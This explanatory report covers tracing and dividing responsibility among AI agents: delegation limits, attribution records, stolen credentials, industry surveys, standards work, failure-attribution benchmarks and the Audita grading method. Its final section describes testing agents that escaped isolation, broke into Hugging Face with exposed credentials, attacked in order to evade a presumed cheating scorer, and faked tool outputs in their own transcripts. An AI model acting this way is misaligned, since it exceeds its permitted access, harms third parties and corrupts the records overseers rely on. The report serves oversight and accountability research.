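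For the refund, employee 17's approval covers $900 on one claim, the orchestrator may pass on approved payments of up to $1,000, and the sub-agent's key allows $5,000. The sub-agent can pay only what all three allow, which is $900 on that claim. Without an approval, the chain would start from the bank's standing permission to pay $200, and the sub-agent could pay no more than that. The payment tool has to enforce the chain's limit instead of the key's $5,000 limit.

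Some actions need permission from more than one person. Besanson's default is that everyone relevant must agree, and a company has to declare in advance any action that one person can approve alone. If one approval were enough by default, an agent could pick whichever manager was easiest to persuade.

### A record for every action

Besanson's framework, SARC, also requires an attribution record for each action:

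α = ⟨P, planner, executor, tool, auth, C⟩

P is the chain of people and agents, and C is the set of rules the software checked. Each field supports a particular conclusion and can fail in its own way.

| Field | Entry for the refund | What a sound entry proves | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Employee 17, orchestrator, sub-agent | Who passed the task to whom | Several employees sharing one login |
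| Planner | Orchestrator | Which agent chose the action | Two agents using the same identity |
| Executor | Sub-agent | Which agent called the tool | A stolen key |
| Tool | Payment tool | Which tool the agent used | A call that bypasses the recorder |
| Auth | $900 on this claim | What the whole chain allowed at the time | A tool that applies the sub-agent's own limit |
| C | "Approval above $200: passed" | Which rules the software checked, and the results | A missing rule, or false data about the approval |

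The records form a tree, with each sub-agent's actions attached to the step that assigned them. Besanson insists that the orchestrator keep the sub-agent's full record. A summary such as "the agent decided to issue a refund" would not show whether employee 17 approved the payment or the agents made it on their own.

None of the six fields shows what prompted the action, so the planted $190 instruction could produce a flawless record. SARC deals with this elsewhere by tagging outside material with its source and checking the tag before a high-stakes action. Besanson tested SARC on a simulated purchasing task, which is weak evidence of how accurately a company's systems would fill in these records.

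### Stolen keys and shared accounts

All these methods assume that a credential belongs to one agent or person. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says this assumption often fails because a permanent key for a service doesn't prove identity. Anyone who obtains the key can use it, and people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

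If a thief uses the sub-agent's key to pay $150 to an accomplice, the payment record will name the sub-agent, and a tamper-evident log will preserve that mistake. Taking over the agent itself has much the same effect. Security guidance reported by Enterprise Security Tech describes compromised agents approving payments while appearing legitimate in audit logs.

Keys that expire quickly and work with only one service limit what a thief can do with them. NIST also recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, in which the caller must prove it holds a secret key linked to the token, so a copied token is useless by itself. This helps much less if the thief controls the agent, because the agent can supply the proof. *AI Identity* describes another safeguard, a vault that keeps the real credentials and gives agents only references to them.

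A shared service account prevents attribution even if no credentials are stolen. If ten agents call the payment tool as "payments-service", the record can't show which of them paid. If an agent runs under an employee's own account, its actions appear to be the employee's. The employee can then be blamed for a payment they never saw, or blame the agent for one they made themselves.

Even a genuine approval proves little if the person giving it approves requests by reflex. NIST warns that agents can create this habit by asking for approval too often.

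### How many companies can trace an agent's actions?

A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, suggests that most companies can't reliably trace agents' actions. Only 28% of organisations could do so "to a human or system across all environments". Only 21% kept a real-time inventory of their agents, and 84% doubted that they could pass an audit of agents' behaviour or access.

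The survey ran online in September and October 2025 and received 285 responses from IT and security professionals. Strata Identity, which sells software for managing identities, paid for it and helped write the questionnaire. Strata benefits if companies believe their present systems are inadequate, although the Alliance's analysts interpreted the data. Respondents described their own organisations, and nobody tested their answers by asking them to trace an action.

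Strata describes the same 28% as able to trace actions to "a human sponsor", but under the Alliance's wording, a bank that could trace the $900 only as far as "the payments system" might count as a success. So the share that could name a person may be below 28%.

The survey helps explain the low figure. Strata reports that 44% of organisations authenticated agents with permanent keys and 35% relied on shared service accounts. The Alliance's version of the 44% figure includes organisations that only planned to use such keys.

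A second Alliance survey supports this. In Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of organizations couldn't clearly tell agents' activity from people's. Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) describes the 68% as unable to tell the two apart "very clearly", so they may include companies that could do so fairly well. It reports that 43% used shared or generic service accounts and 31% said agents sometimes operated under a human user's identity. Aembit, which also sells identity software, commissioned the survey. The exact percentages deserve caution, but shared accounts and borrowed identities would cause this problem in any company that uses them.

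### Standards are still at an early stage

NIST has no finished standard for agents' identities. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for a possible project. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how to link an agent's identity to a person's, how to handle authority that an agent exercises for someone else, and how to tie its actions back to human authorisation. The $900 payment record lacks these links.

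*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. In mid-November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page still listed the project as "Soliciting Comments". ("SI" is short for "Super Intelligence", meaning AI.) The centre had released a summary of the responses but not a draft project description. It plans to eventually publish a practical guide with example systems built from commercial products.

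On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised related guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse, and a bank can apply them to its agents now. In October, Booth (2026) continued NIST's series of posts on agents with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Other groups are developing Transaction Tokens, which would carry the details of an authorisation along a chain of people and agents and narrow the permission as it is passed on.

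Companies can start with NIST's general guidelines on digital identity. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found a consensus among filings to a separate NIST inquiry that those guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. The government itself has no unified system across agencies for establishing agents' identities, according to Doug Cossa, an official quoted in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

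### When the customer sends an agent

The NCCoE plans to begin with agents inside organisations and leave external agents from untrusted sources until later. That makes the first project manageable, but banks and shops may face such external agents every day.

Suppose a customer's personal assistant contacts the bank to dispute a $140 charge. If the assistant signs in with the customer's password, the bank sees only the customer. If it identifies itself as an AI assistant, the bank knows roughly what it is dealing with but not whether the customer sent it. With a delegation token, the bank can check that the customer allowed the assistant to dispute charges but not to change the account that receives the refund.

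The customer's agent also needs proof that it has reached the real bank. South and colleagues give the example of a hospital's agent settling a claim with an insurer's agent, where an impostor could pose as the hospital and submit false bills.

A bank is well placed to solve this problem because it already knows its customers. It could let them register an assistant in its app and choose what the assistant may do. A shop that has never dealt with the customer would have to rely on an outside identity provider. NIST reports that the FIDO Alliance, which develops sign-in standards, is in the early stages of looking at credentials that link an agent to its user. NIST also expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is easier.

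Under the doctrine of apparent authority, someone can be responsible for what their agent does if a reasonable outsider would have believed the agent had permission. South and colleagues think it is uncertain how courts will apply this to AI. A signed token would give the bank firmer evidence of permission than appearances, and it would protect a customer whose assistant had exceeded its limits. It wouldn't settle who was to blame if several agents had contributed to the loss.

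### Tracing without naming everyone

Identifying agents can expose the people who use them. Chan and colleagues observe that if agents take over someone's shopping, correspondence and banking, information about the agents is almost the same as information about that person. This information may also be easier to collect, because much of the activity passes through a few companies. Governments or those companies could abuse it for surveillance.

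South and colleagues acknowledge that their own design has a similar weakness, because an identity provider that takes part in every sign-in can see which services a person's agent visits. The provider could give the agent a different pseudonym at each service, which would stop the services from linking their records of it. Another option is a verifiable credential, a signed statement from which the holder reveals only the necessary parts. A shop could learn that an agent may spend $100 without learning its user's name. But such credentials need further work before they can match OpenID Connect's established methods for renewing and cancelling permissions.

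Pseudonyms are compatible with attribution if someone can link them to real people when there is good reason. Chan and colleagues suggest releasing identifying details only after an investigator shows a compelling need, an independent adjudicator approves, or both. This is reasonable for payments, but less reassuring for someone using an agent to research an illness or contact a journalist, because whoever holds the link could leak it or hand it to a government.

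For such uses, it is often better not to collect identity. South and colleagues note that an agent searching the web needs no special authorisation. Chan and colleagues would limit data collection according to the risk of the activity, and cite the US derivatives regulator, which collects identifying information on traders above a certain volume. A bank could answer an anonymous agent's questions about its fees but require a delegation token before discussing an account.

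### Agents on private machines

Someone can also download a model and run an agent on their own computer. There is then no company operating the agent that could attach an identifier to it, monitor its actions or keep a log. Chan and colleagues warn that a malicious user might do this to avoid detection. They suggest that companies renting out computing power could watch for very large deployments, but this would not catch a single agent on a laptop.

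Delegation tokens still work for honest users. South and colleagues say that people and organisations can issue them for agents they host themselves, so the bank could accept such an agent on the same terms as any other. The token would show who had delegated the task but would be weaker evidence of which model the agent was running. In their design the agent's owner controls its keys, so the owner could probably register one model and run another. The owner could also alter or delete the agent's logs, so the bank would have to rely on its own record of what the agent asked for.

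A fraudster has no reason to present a token. An agent on a private machine can log in to the bank's website with a stolen password and file a false claim, and the bank's records will lead to the victim. The bank can make this harder by requiring confirmation on another device before it sends money to a new account. *AI Identity* describes an existing protocol, CIBA, that lets a request start on one device while the user approves it on another. The fraudster would then need the customer's phone as well as the password, or would have to persuade the customer to approve the request.

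## Can responsibility be divided when several agents cause a harm?

A complete record can show which agent made a payment and who authorised it, but not whose action made the difference. Suppose the bank splits refunds between several agents. A customer claims back $140 that the shop has already refunded, and writes to both the claims address and the complaints address. The bank's rules require an agent to ask the outside service about earlier refunds before ordering a payment. The claims agent and the complaints agent both skip this check, and each tells the payment agent to refund $140. The payment software pays only once per charge, so the bank loses $140, the same amount it would have lost if only one of them had skipped the check.

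If only one agent had done the check, the bank would still have lost the money through the other's instruction. Each vendor could therefore argue that its agent's mistake made no difference. Nian and colleagues point out that joint harms like this arise from a web of actions rather than a single delegation chain, and they consider tracing who actually caused an outcome a largely open problem.

### Looking for one decisive mistake

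Most research so far has tried to identify a single responsible agent. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this, Who&When. It contains 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems, which mostly answer practical questions using tools such as a web browser. For each log, experts marked the responsible agent and the step where it made the decisive error.

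An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, assuming the earlier steps stayed the same and the later ones adjusted to the correction. If a log contains several decisive errors, the failure is attributed to the earliest one.

The experts applied this definition by reading the logs and judging what would have happened. Three of them spent about 84 hours doing this, or 27 minutes per log, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own answers. They settled the doubtful cases by discussion, so the benchmark's reference answers depend partly on judgement. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a benchmark that allows for several perspectives on a failure.

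Zhang and colleagues then asked a language model, GPT-4o, to find the agents at fault. It either read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half that seemed to contain the mistake. The table averages their results over two kinds of system, with and without access to the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
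|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The main results, 53.5% accuracy in identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% in identifying the step, come from different methods. The method that was best at identifying the agent did worse than guessing at identifying the step.

### How much better are the methods now?

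*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) appears to report the highest scores published since then. Its method identified the right agent in 72.3% of the Who&When logs and the exact step in 52.7%. It uses a language model to map which steps relied on information from earlier ones, then traces how a suspected error spread. In one log, an agent fetched a correct ranking of films, another agent overlooked a film when comparing that ranking with a second one, and a later step reported five shared films instead of six. The map connected these steps, and the method correctly identified the comparison as the error.

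The gain comes more from the method than from newer models. When the same model just read the whole log, it found the right step 17.9% of the time. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, also traced how errors spread, using GPT-4o, the model from the 2025 experiments. They found the right step in 32.8% of logs from a hand-built system and 50.0% of logs from automatically generated systems.

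Long logs are still a serious problem. On logs with 33 to 130 steps, Deng and colleagues' method identified the exact faulty step only 17.2% of the time. It scored 80.3% on part of a successor benchmark, Who&When Pro, but the benchmark's creators had planted the errors. A model that simply read the whole log scored 69.7% on the same part.

These tools may be more useful for narrowing a search. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduced another benchmark, TraceElephant, which has two parts. *ReCast* (2026) reports a method that, on one part, ranked the right step first in 36% of cases and among its top five in 78%. On the other part, it ranked the right step first in 27% of cases. An investigator could read five steps closely instead of a hundred, as long as nobody assumed the top-ranked step was the right one.

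Scores for naming the agent deserve less weight. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o named the right agent in about 60% of the logs from the hand-built system but found the right step in only 7%, so it often blamed the right agent for the wrong reason. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that, on the same logs, a crude program that looked for error messages, repetition and drift from the task named the right agent 65.5% of the time, compared with 50.0% for a GPT-4o judge.

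Even a weak method can be informative when applied to many failures. All three of Zhang and colleagues' methods identified the agent that made decisive errors most often in the hand-built system. The bank could use such a method to decide which agent to repair first, but not to tell a vendor that its agent caused a particular loss.

Greater accuracy wouldn't resolve the double instruction, because the problem is in the definition. If someone corrects only the claims agent's instruction, the complaints agent's instruction still triggers the refund, and vice versa. Under a strict reading of the definition, there is therefore no decisive error. Under a looser reading, in which correcting one step also makes every later step correct, all the blame falls on whichever agent wrote first.

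### How Audita works

In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) propose a six-step system that grades every contribution. They designed it for robots in factories and warehouses, but the method also applies to software agents.

1. Each agent signs every message it sends. The message lists the earlier messages that prompted it and states the effect it is meant to have, such as "refund $140 on this charge". The system stores the messages in a tamper-evident log.
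2. After an incident, an investigator defines the harm precisely, for example "the bank refunded a charge that the shop had already refunded".
3. Software works backwards through the citations and collects every message that led to the harm. It also lists any action that a rule required but nobody took.
4. It checks whether the intended effect of each message occurred and contributed to the harm, and drops any message that had no such effect.
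5. It tests which of the remaining actions and omissions would have averted the harm if they had been different, and grades them.
6. It reruns the incident with the supposed cause changed. If the risk of harm doesn't fall by a margin set in advance, the system doesn't report the cause.

The rerun is the main advance over the Who&When labels, which are based on experts' judgments of what would have happened. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) states a similar requirement in its title.

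The grade is

grade = 1 ÷ (|X| + |W|)

X is a set of actions or omissions. Changing all of them would have averted the harm, but changing only some of them would not. W is a set of other facts that must be kept as they actually were in the test. The bars mean the number of items in each set. An agent that is part of several such causes gets the highest of its grades.

In the double-instruction case, changing either instruction alone doesn't prevent the refund, but changing both does. X therefore contains both instructions and W is empty, so each agent's responsibility is 1 ÷ (2 + 0) = 1/2.

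W matters when removing one cause would have let another take effect. Suppose the complaints agent is a backup that does nothing because the claims agent has already ordered the refund. Without the claims agent's instruction, the backup would have made the same mistake. To show that the instruction caused the actual payment, the test removes it while keeping the backup inactive. X then contains the instruction and W contains the backup's inaction, so the claims agent's degree of responsibility is 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 1/2.

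### A cancelled instruction and a missing halt

Suppose both agents skip the check, but an employee cancels the complaints agent's instruction before the payment agent acts on it. The cancelled instruction had no effect, so Audita drops it before the counterfactual test and gives the complaints agent 0 and the claims agent 1. The report still records that the complaints agent broke the rule, which gives the bank a reason to fix that agent.

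In another version, the claims agent checks properly, finds no earlier refund and orders the payment. The shop then reports that it has just refunded the customer. The bank's rules require a monitoring agent to halt the payment, but that agent does nothing. Audita treats the missing halt as a possible cause. A halt would have stopped the payment, so the monitoring agent gets 1. The claims agent also gets 1, even though it followed every rule, because there would have been no payment without its instruction.

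| Case | Agent | Causal grade | Broke a rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sufficient instructions | Claims agent | 1/2 | Yes |
| | Complaints agent | 1/2 | Yes |
| | Payment agent | 1 | No |
| One instruction cancelled | Claims agent | 1 | Yes |
| | Complaints agent | 0 | Yes |
| | Payment agent | 1 | No |
| Missing halt | Monitoring agent | 1 | Yes |
| | Claims agent | 1 | No |
| | Payment agent | 1 | No |

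The grades measure how much the harm depended on each agent. They aren't shares of a fixed total, which is why they add up to 2 or 3 in each case. The payment agent always gets 1, since no money could move without it. If responsibility depended on the grade alone, the payment agent in the first case would look twice as responsible as either of the agents whose instructions it merely followed. Audita labels an agent that faithfully passed on what it received a "conduit", and Du and Chen find an agent culpable only if it both broke a duty and contributed to the harm.

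When evidence is missing, an agent's grade may have to be given as a range. If someone deletes the complaints agent's instruction from the log, its fingerprint still shows that a message is missing. The claims agent's grade is then "between 1/2 and 1", because it may or may not have been the only cause.

### What has to be true for the grades to hold

Audita's guarantees hold only if investigators can replay the incident exactly, agents influence each other only through the recorded channel, and nobody steals a signing key.

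Exact replay usually fails for hosted commercial models. It requires the same model weights, random seeds and software, and even running several replays at once can change the rounding enough to alter the result. A bank that reaches a model over the internet controls none of this. The bank would also need a simulated payment system, so that replays don't refund a real customer each time, and stored replies from the outside service.

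For hosted models, Du and Chen replace exact replay with repeated trials. Suppose the bank replays the incident 100 times with the suspected cause and 100 times without it, and accepts a 5% chance of reporting a false cause. By their formula, removing the suspected cause must reduce the share of runs that end in a wrong refund by about 30 percentage points more than the margin the bank set in advance before the bank can report it as a cause. With 1,000 replays of each version, the reduction must exceed the margin by about 9 points. The test would still detect a strong cause, but it could easily miss a mistake that only slightly raised the chance of a wrong refund. If the model has changed since the incident, the test is even less reliable, because the bank would be testing a different agent from the one that made the payment.

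A bank may well violate the other two assumptions, although using a hosted model doesn't by itself do so. Its agents might influence each other through a shared customer database or an employee's phone call. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination in a simulation to unrecorded channels, Audita missed responsibility worth 0.157 on their scale, but didn't assign it to anyone else. The bank's agents might also share a key, since many companies give several agents one account. A valid signature would then identify only the group.

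### How well did it do in experiments?

Du and Chen first ran teams of language models on school mathematics problems, with some planted faults. They measured error as the total difference between the reported grades and the correct ones.

| Method | Error on mathematics failures |
|---|---|
| Language model reads the log and names a culprit | 0.589 |
| Change one action at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley values, which divide credit using game theory | 0.223 |
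| Audita, without the correct answers | 0.159 |

In 138 of the 145 failures, the agent that made the mistake shared responsibility with the agent that combined the team's answers, which could have prevented the failure by fulfilling its duty. A method that can name only one responsible agent would therefore be at least partly wrong about nearly all of the 145 failures.

In simulated factory accidents, Audita made no errors, including in cases with two sufficient causes, a cancelled command or a missing halt. In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, it assigned no blame, while the language models named a culprit every time, even though the prompt offered "none" as an answer. This is a good reason to establish that someone was at fault before asking a language model who it was.

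Du and Chen calculated the correct grades from the same theory of responsibility that Audita uses, though with separate code. Audita's perfect score therefore shows that the software applies the theory accurately, but not that the theory divides responsibility fairly.

The simulations were based partly on 42 public records of robot accidents. None of those accidents had two causes that were each sufficient, so the case that gives each agent 1/2 may be rare in practice. In 11 of the accidents, someone had failed to apply a safeguard. If agents' failures follow a similar pattern, grading responsibility for a failure to halt will matter more than splitting responsibility for an instruction that two agents both gave.

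Audita also lost its advantage when it had only an ordinary log. On Who&When, where nobody can rerun the incidents, a reduced version named the right agent in 40.8% of cases, while ordinary methods using the same model scored between 41.3% and 51.1%. Computing time also limits how many possible causes Audita can consider, because each extra one roughly doubles the time. A calculation with 14 possible causes took about a minute, so one with 20 would take over an hour.

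### What a record can't certify

Du and Chen also prove that if agents can follow their duties and still make honest mistakes, no test for misconduct based only on the record can both clear every agent that followed its duties and catch every agent whose wrong output caused harm. This applies to both human and software auditors.

The proof uses an agent that did everything required of it and still reached a wrong answer that caused harm. The test would have to both clear the agent because it followed its duties and flag it because its wrong answer caused harm, which is a contradiction.

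For example, the refund agent might make every required check and then pay a claim supported by a convincing forged receipt. The record can show that the agent followed the rules, but not that the receipt was forged. An auditor has to learn that from another source, such as the shop. Du and Chen show that a test without this gap could also check whether any answer to the task was right, so a bank that had one could have used it before paying.

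This limit is a reason for the bank to separate two questions after a wrong refund: whether its agent broke a rule, and whether the rule was good enough. The bank can often answer the first from a good record, but it can't answer the second by auditing the agent's conduct.

### Recovering authorship without a log

By the time a customer complains about a false statement in an email that several agents helped to write, the vendor may have deleted its logs, leaving only the text. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called implicit execution tracing to recover which agent wrote each part.

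Each agent has its own secret key. As its model generates text, the software slightly shifts the probabilities of the next word, or part of a word, in a pattern that depends on the key. A reader shouldn't notice the marking, and it did not significantly affect accuracy in tests on arithmetic and school mathematics. Later, an auditor who holds all the keys moves a window along the text, measures which agent's pattern fits best, and looks for places where the best fit changes.

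With four to six agents, the method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. Language models given only the unmarked text assigned less than 33% correctly.

The paper also reports scores of 21.5% to 24.5% for a different task on different data. The researchers removed the agents' names from Who&When logs, used the hidden marks to restore them, and then asked a language model which agent was at fault. The comparable scores on intact logs were 33% to 54%. Without the marks, removing the names cut the scores to between 0% and 4%. The marks therefore recovered roughly half of the original accuracy, which was already low.

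The method works only if every agent cooperates when it writes. The software must also be able to adjust the model's choice of words, and a customer of a hosted model may not be able to do that. Heavy rewriting gradually destroys the marks, and the researchers didn't test deliberate forgery. The marks also can't show which agent decided to make a payment. They might show that the complaints agent wrote "your refund is approved", but another agent could have made that decision.

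### Why a causal grade doesn't settle legal fault

Negligence has four elements: a duty, a breach of that duty, harm, and a causal link between the breach and the harm. Du and Chen organise Audita's reports around these elements, but the causal grade addresses only causation. They describe the reports as evidence for courts, insurers and regulators, and say that dividing legal liability involves doctrine and discretion that causal structure can't supply.

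The grade is related to a test in tort law, under which an act counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm. Each instruction in the double refund passes, since either was enough once the payment agent acted on it. Du and Chen prove that, in the kinds of incident they study, Audita and this test identify the same causes. But the legal test gives only a yes-or-no result, and it doesn't imply that a grade of 1/2 means paying half the damages.

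Dividing the $140 in proportion to the grades of 1/2, 1/2 and 1 would assign $35 each to the claims and complaints agents and $70 to the payment agent, even though the payment agent broke no rule. Shapley values, unlike the grades, add up to one, but here they would assign the payment agent even more, about $93. Any sensible division has to start with who did something wrong, which depends on the duties.

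Findings of culpability depend heavily on which duties are chosen. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of conduct, the finding changed in 69.8% of incidents. Audita also counts a failure to act as an omission only if someone registered a duty to act. If the bank had never told the monitoring agent to halt such payments, the analysis would not include its failure to do so, although the bank would have lost the same $140. A company that writes its own list of duties could therefore look better by keeping it short. Attaching duties to a risk tier would make them harder to leave out.

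An attacker can also give an innocent agent a high causal grade. Suppose a compromised payment agent makes a fraudulent payment only when it receives a message from the claims agent, and cites that message as its reason. Without the message there would have been no fraud, so the claims agent correctly gets a grade of 1. In 600 simulated incidents, Du and Chen's attacks raised an innocent agent's grade to 1 every time. Audita never classed the innocent agent as culpable, because that agent hadn't broken a duty, but a court or insurer that looked only at the grades would have blamed it.

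Finally, dividing responsibility between the claims agent and the complaints agent may help the bank's engineers, but if the bank runs both, it makes little difference to a customer with a complaint. The bank is responsible for both agents, and it, not the agents, pays any damages. The division matters more if two vendors supplied the agents and the bank wants to recover its $140. The vendors' contracts could specify who pays when both agents break the same rule, and an audit would then only have to establish whether they did.

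## What could investigators reconstruct after real incidents?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Investigators could reconstruct the agents' actions in great detail because OpenAI had kept records of those actions and of the agents' written reasoning. But nine days passed between the agents' first command on Hugging Face's systems and the discovery that they were OpenAI's. The main accounts still differ on what the agents were trying to achieve and whether they managed to falsify their own records.

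OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well two models could hack. Each agent had to attack a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against cyberattacks to see the models' full ability, and meant to keep the agents apart from each other and off the internet. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of them.

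The agents all had access to an internal store of software packages. They used it to leave each other messages and to get onto the internet, where they found Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of the systems that process Hugging Face's datasets and copied private data and code.

### Who could tell whose agents they were?

| Holder | Records | What the records couldn't show alone |
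|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | More than 17,000 logged events | Which model was behind the attack, or who ran it |
| OpenAI | Agents' transcripts, their messages, security alerts | At first, that the agents had anything to do with Hugging Face's break-in |
| An outside storage account the agents had taken over | Stolen credentials and other files | Who had put them there |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) described an attack by an autonomous agent system but said that which model the system used was still unknown. The company had used AI to analyse its log in hours instead of days. It ran an openly available model on its own machines because commercial models refused to analyse the log, which was full of attack commands.

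The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity inside its research systems. Its staff traced the activity to the outside storage account and found Hugging Face credentials there. On 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation.

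A good log on the victim's side wasn't enough to attribute the attack. Attribution also required two companies to compare their findings, and the agents to have left the stolen credentials where OpenAI could find them. A more careful attacker might have left no overlap between the two companies' evidence.

Public disclosure was uneven. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) contrasted the victim's 23-page account, published in late July, with OpenAI's short list. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, the same day an independent report came out.

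### Where the numbers come from

Three researchers, two from the evaluator METR and one from the non-profit Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through the package store and about 700 had joined the attack. The researchers used a different method for each figure.

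The first appears to come from a text search. OpenAI searched its ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the location of the main message board and the two letters that agents put at the start of their messages. The search returned 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from an internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

The second figure, 700, is less certain. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol read about 1,300 transcripts and flag any agent that attacked Hugging Face or did something clearly in support of the attack, such as searching for exposed credentials. The figure therefore includes agents that helped without necessarily entering Hugging Face's systems, and it depends on an AI model's judgement of what counts as helping.

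METR also checked how complete the transcripts were by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. It found the exact action that produced 93 of them and the likely author of six more.

The agents' names alone were little help, because any agent could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, and by the end of 13 July, 19 agents had signed 429 messages. The signatures tied a message to whoever had first claimed a name, but nobody had verified the names. At least one agent acted on a signed message, apparently without checking the signature.

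### What did the agents want?

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarised OpenAI's first account as saying that the agents broke in to steal benchmark solutions. OpenAI's technical report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

METR disagrees. On its account, agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the main message board, they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, so they no longer needed to steal it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, so agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had generated.

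The evidence is the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI model tagged each agent's motives, and an agent could have more than one.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
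| Helping other agents | 21 |

When limited to one main motive per agent, the model labelled it as the scorer for about 60% of agents and as solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a decision was made. But METR's explanation fits the sequence of events better, because it accounts for why agents that already had their answers kept attacking. OpenAI's explanation also has some support, since 89 of the 100 showed some interest in solutions or records.

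Hiding the answers better might have stopped the agents if they wanted the answers, but not if they wanted to deceive a scorer that didn't exist.

### Could investigators trust the transcripts?

Agents have tried to tamper with the records of their actions. METR found at least 96 transcripts, over 7% of its set, in which an agent had made a tool call appear to return something it hadn't. In one test, a command should have printed one word, but the transcript shows a different word that the agent had planted. All the cases METR found were small and obvious experiments. It saw no agent succeed in rewriting earlier parts of a transcript, but says it might have missed skilful tampering.

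OpenAI's report says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless those graders and monitors receive a different record from the transcripts METR was given. Neither report explains the discrepancy. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't set out to verify it.

The records also had ordinary faults. METR's transcripts didn't record when individual actions happened, so the researchers estimated times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In about 139,000 tests against known times, the typical error was 12 seconds, but a tenth of the errors were about a minute or more, and the worst was around nine hours. An error of one minute could make the bank's $900 refund appear to come before its approval. Some activity was missing because an agent's environment had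 reset and wiped its recent history. METR estimates that it had records of a little over 90% of the relevant activity.

The agents had gained administrator access to the package store by 13 July, but OpenAI didn't copy the messages until 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered them in between but can't rule it out. In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as critical to security. The July incident supports this view, because the agents had broken into part of the system that produced the transcripts.

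### An investigation on the company's terms

OpenAI first offered the researchers two days. They began with about 80 transcripts and then received about 200 more, all of which OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that this set covered only about 30% of the relevant agent activity. It invited the researchers back twice, and on the third visit gave them the nearly complete set. They learned only then that agents had successfully falsified tool calls.

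If the investigators had stopped after two days, they would have missed one of their most important findings, even though no one had lied to them. The first selection was reasonable for finding intruders but poorly suited to learning what 1,200 agents had been doing.

The researchers spent six days on site over about two and a half weeks. They took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They needed the models because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, although about 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. METR found its work careless and sometimes too charitable to the agents. For example, one agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under an innocent description, and the model's write-up did not make clear that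 this was deceptive. A second AI reviewer suggested that the first may have been too harsh, because the other agents had approved the change.

OpenAI also limited the investigation. The researchers couldn't run the internal model responsible for most of the attack, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report notes. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one commenter argued that nobody should call a report independent if the company under investigation can redact it and decide whether to invite its authors back. That is a fair objection to the label, but it does less to undermine the findings, since several of them embarrassed OpenAI.

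### The warnings before the break-in

The agreed questions left out whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate and how it had handled earlier signs of trouble. OpenAI's own report has more on this.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff or systems noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI's report mentions no halt |
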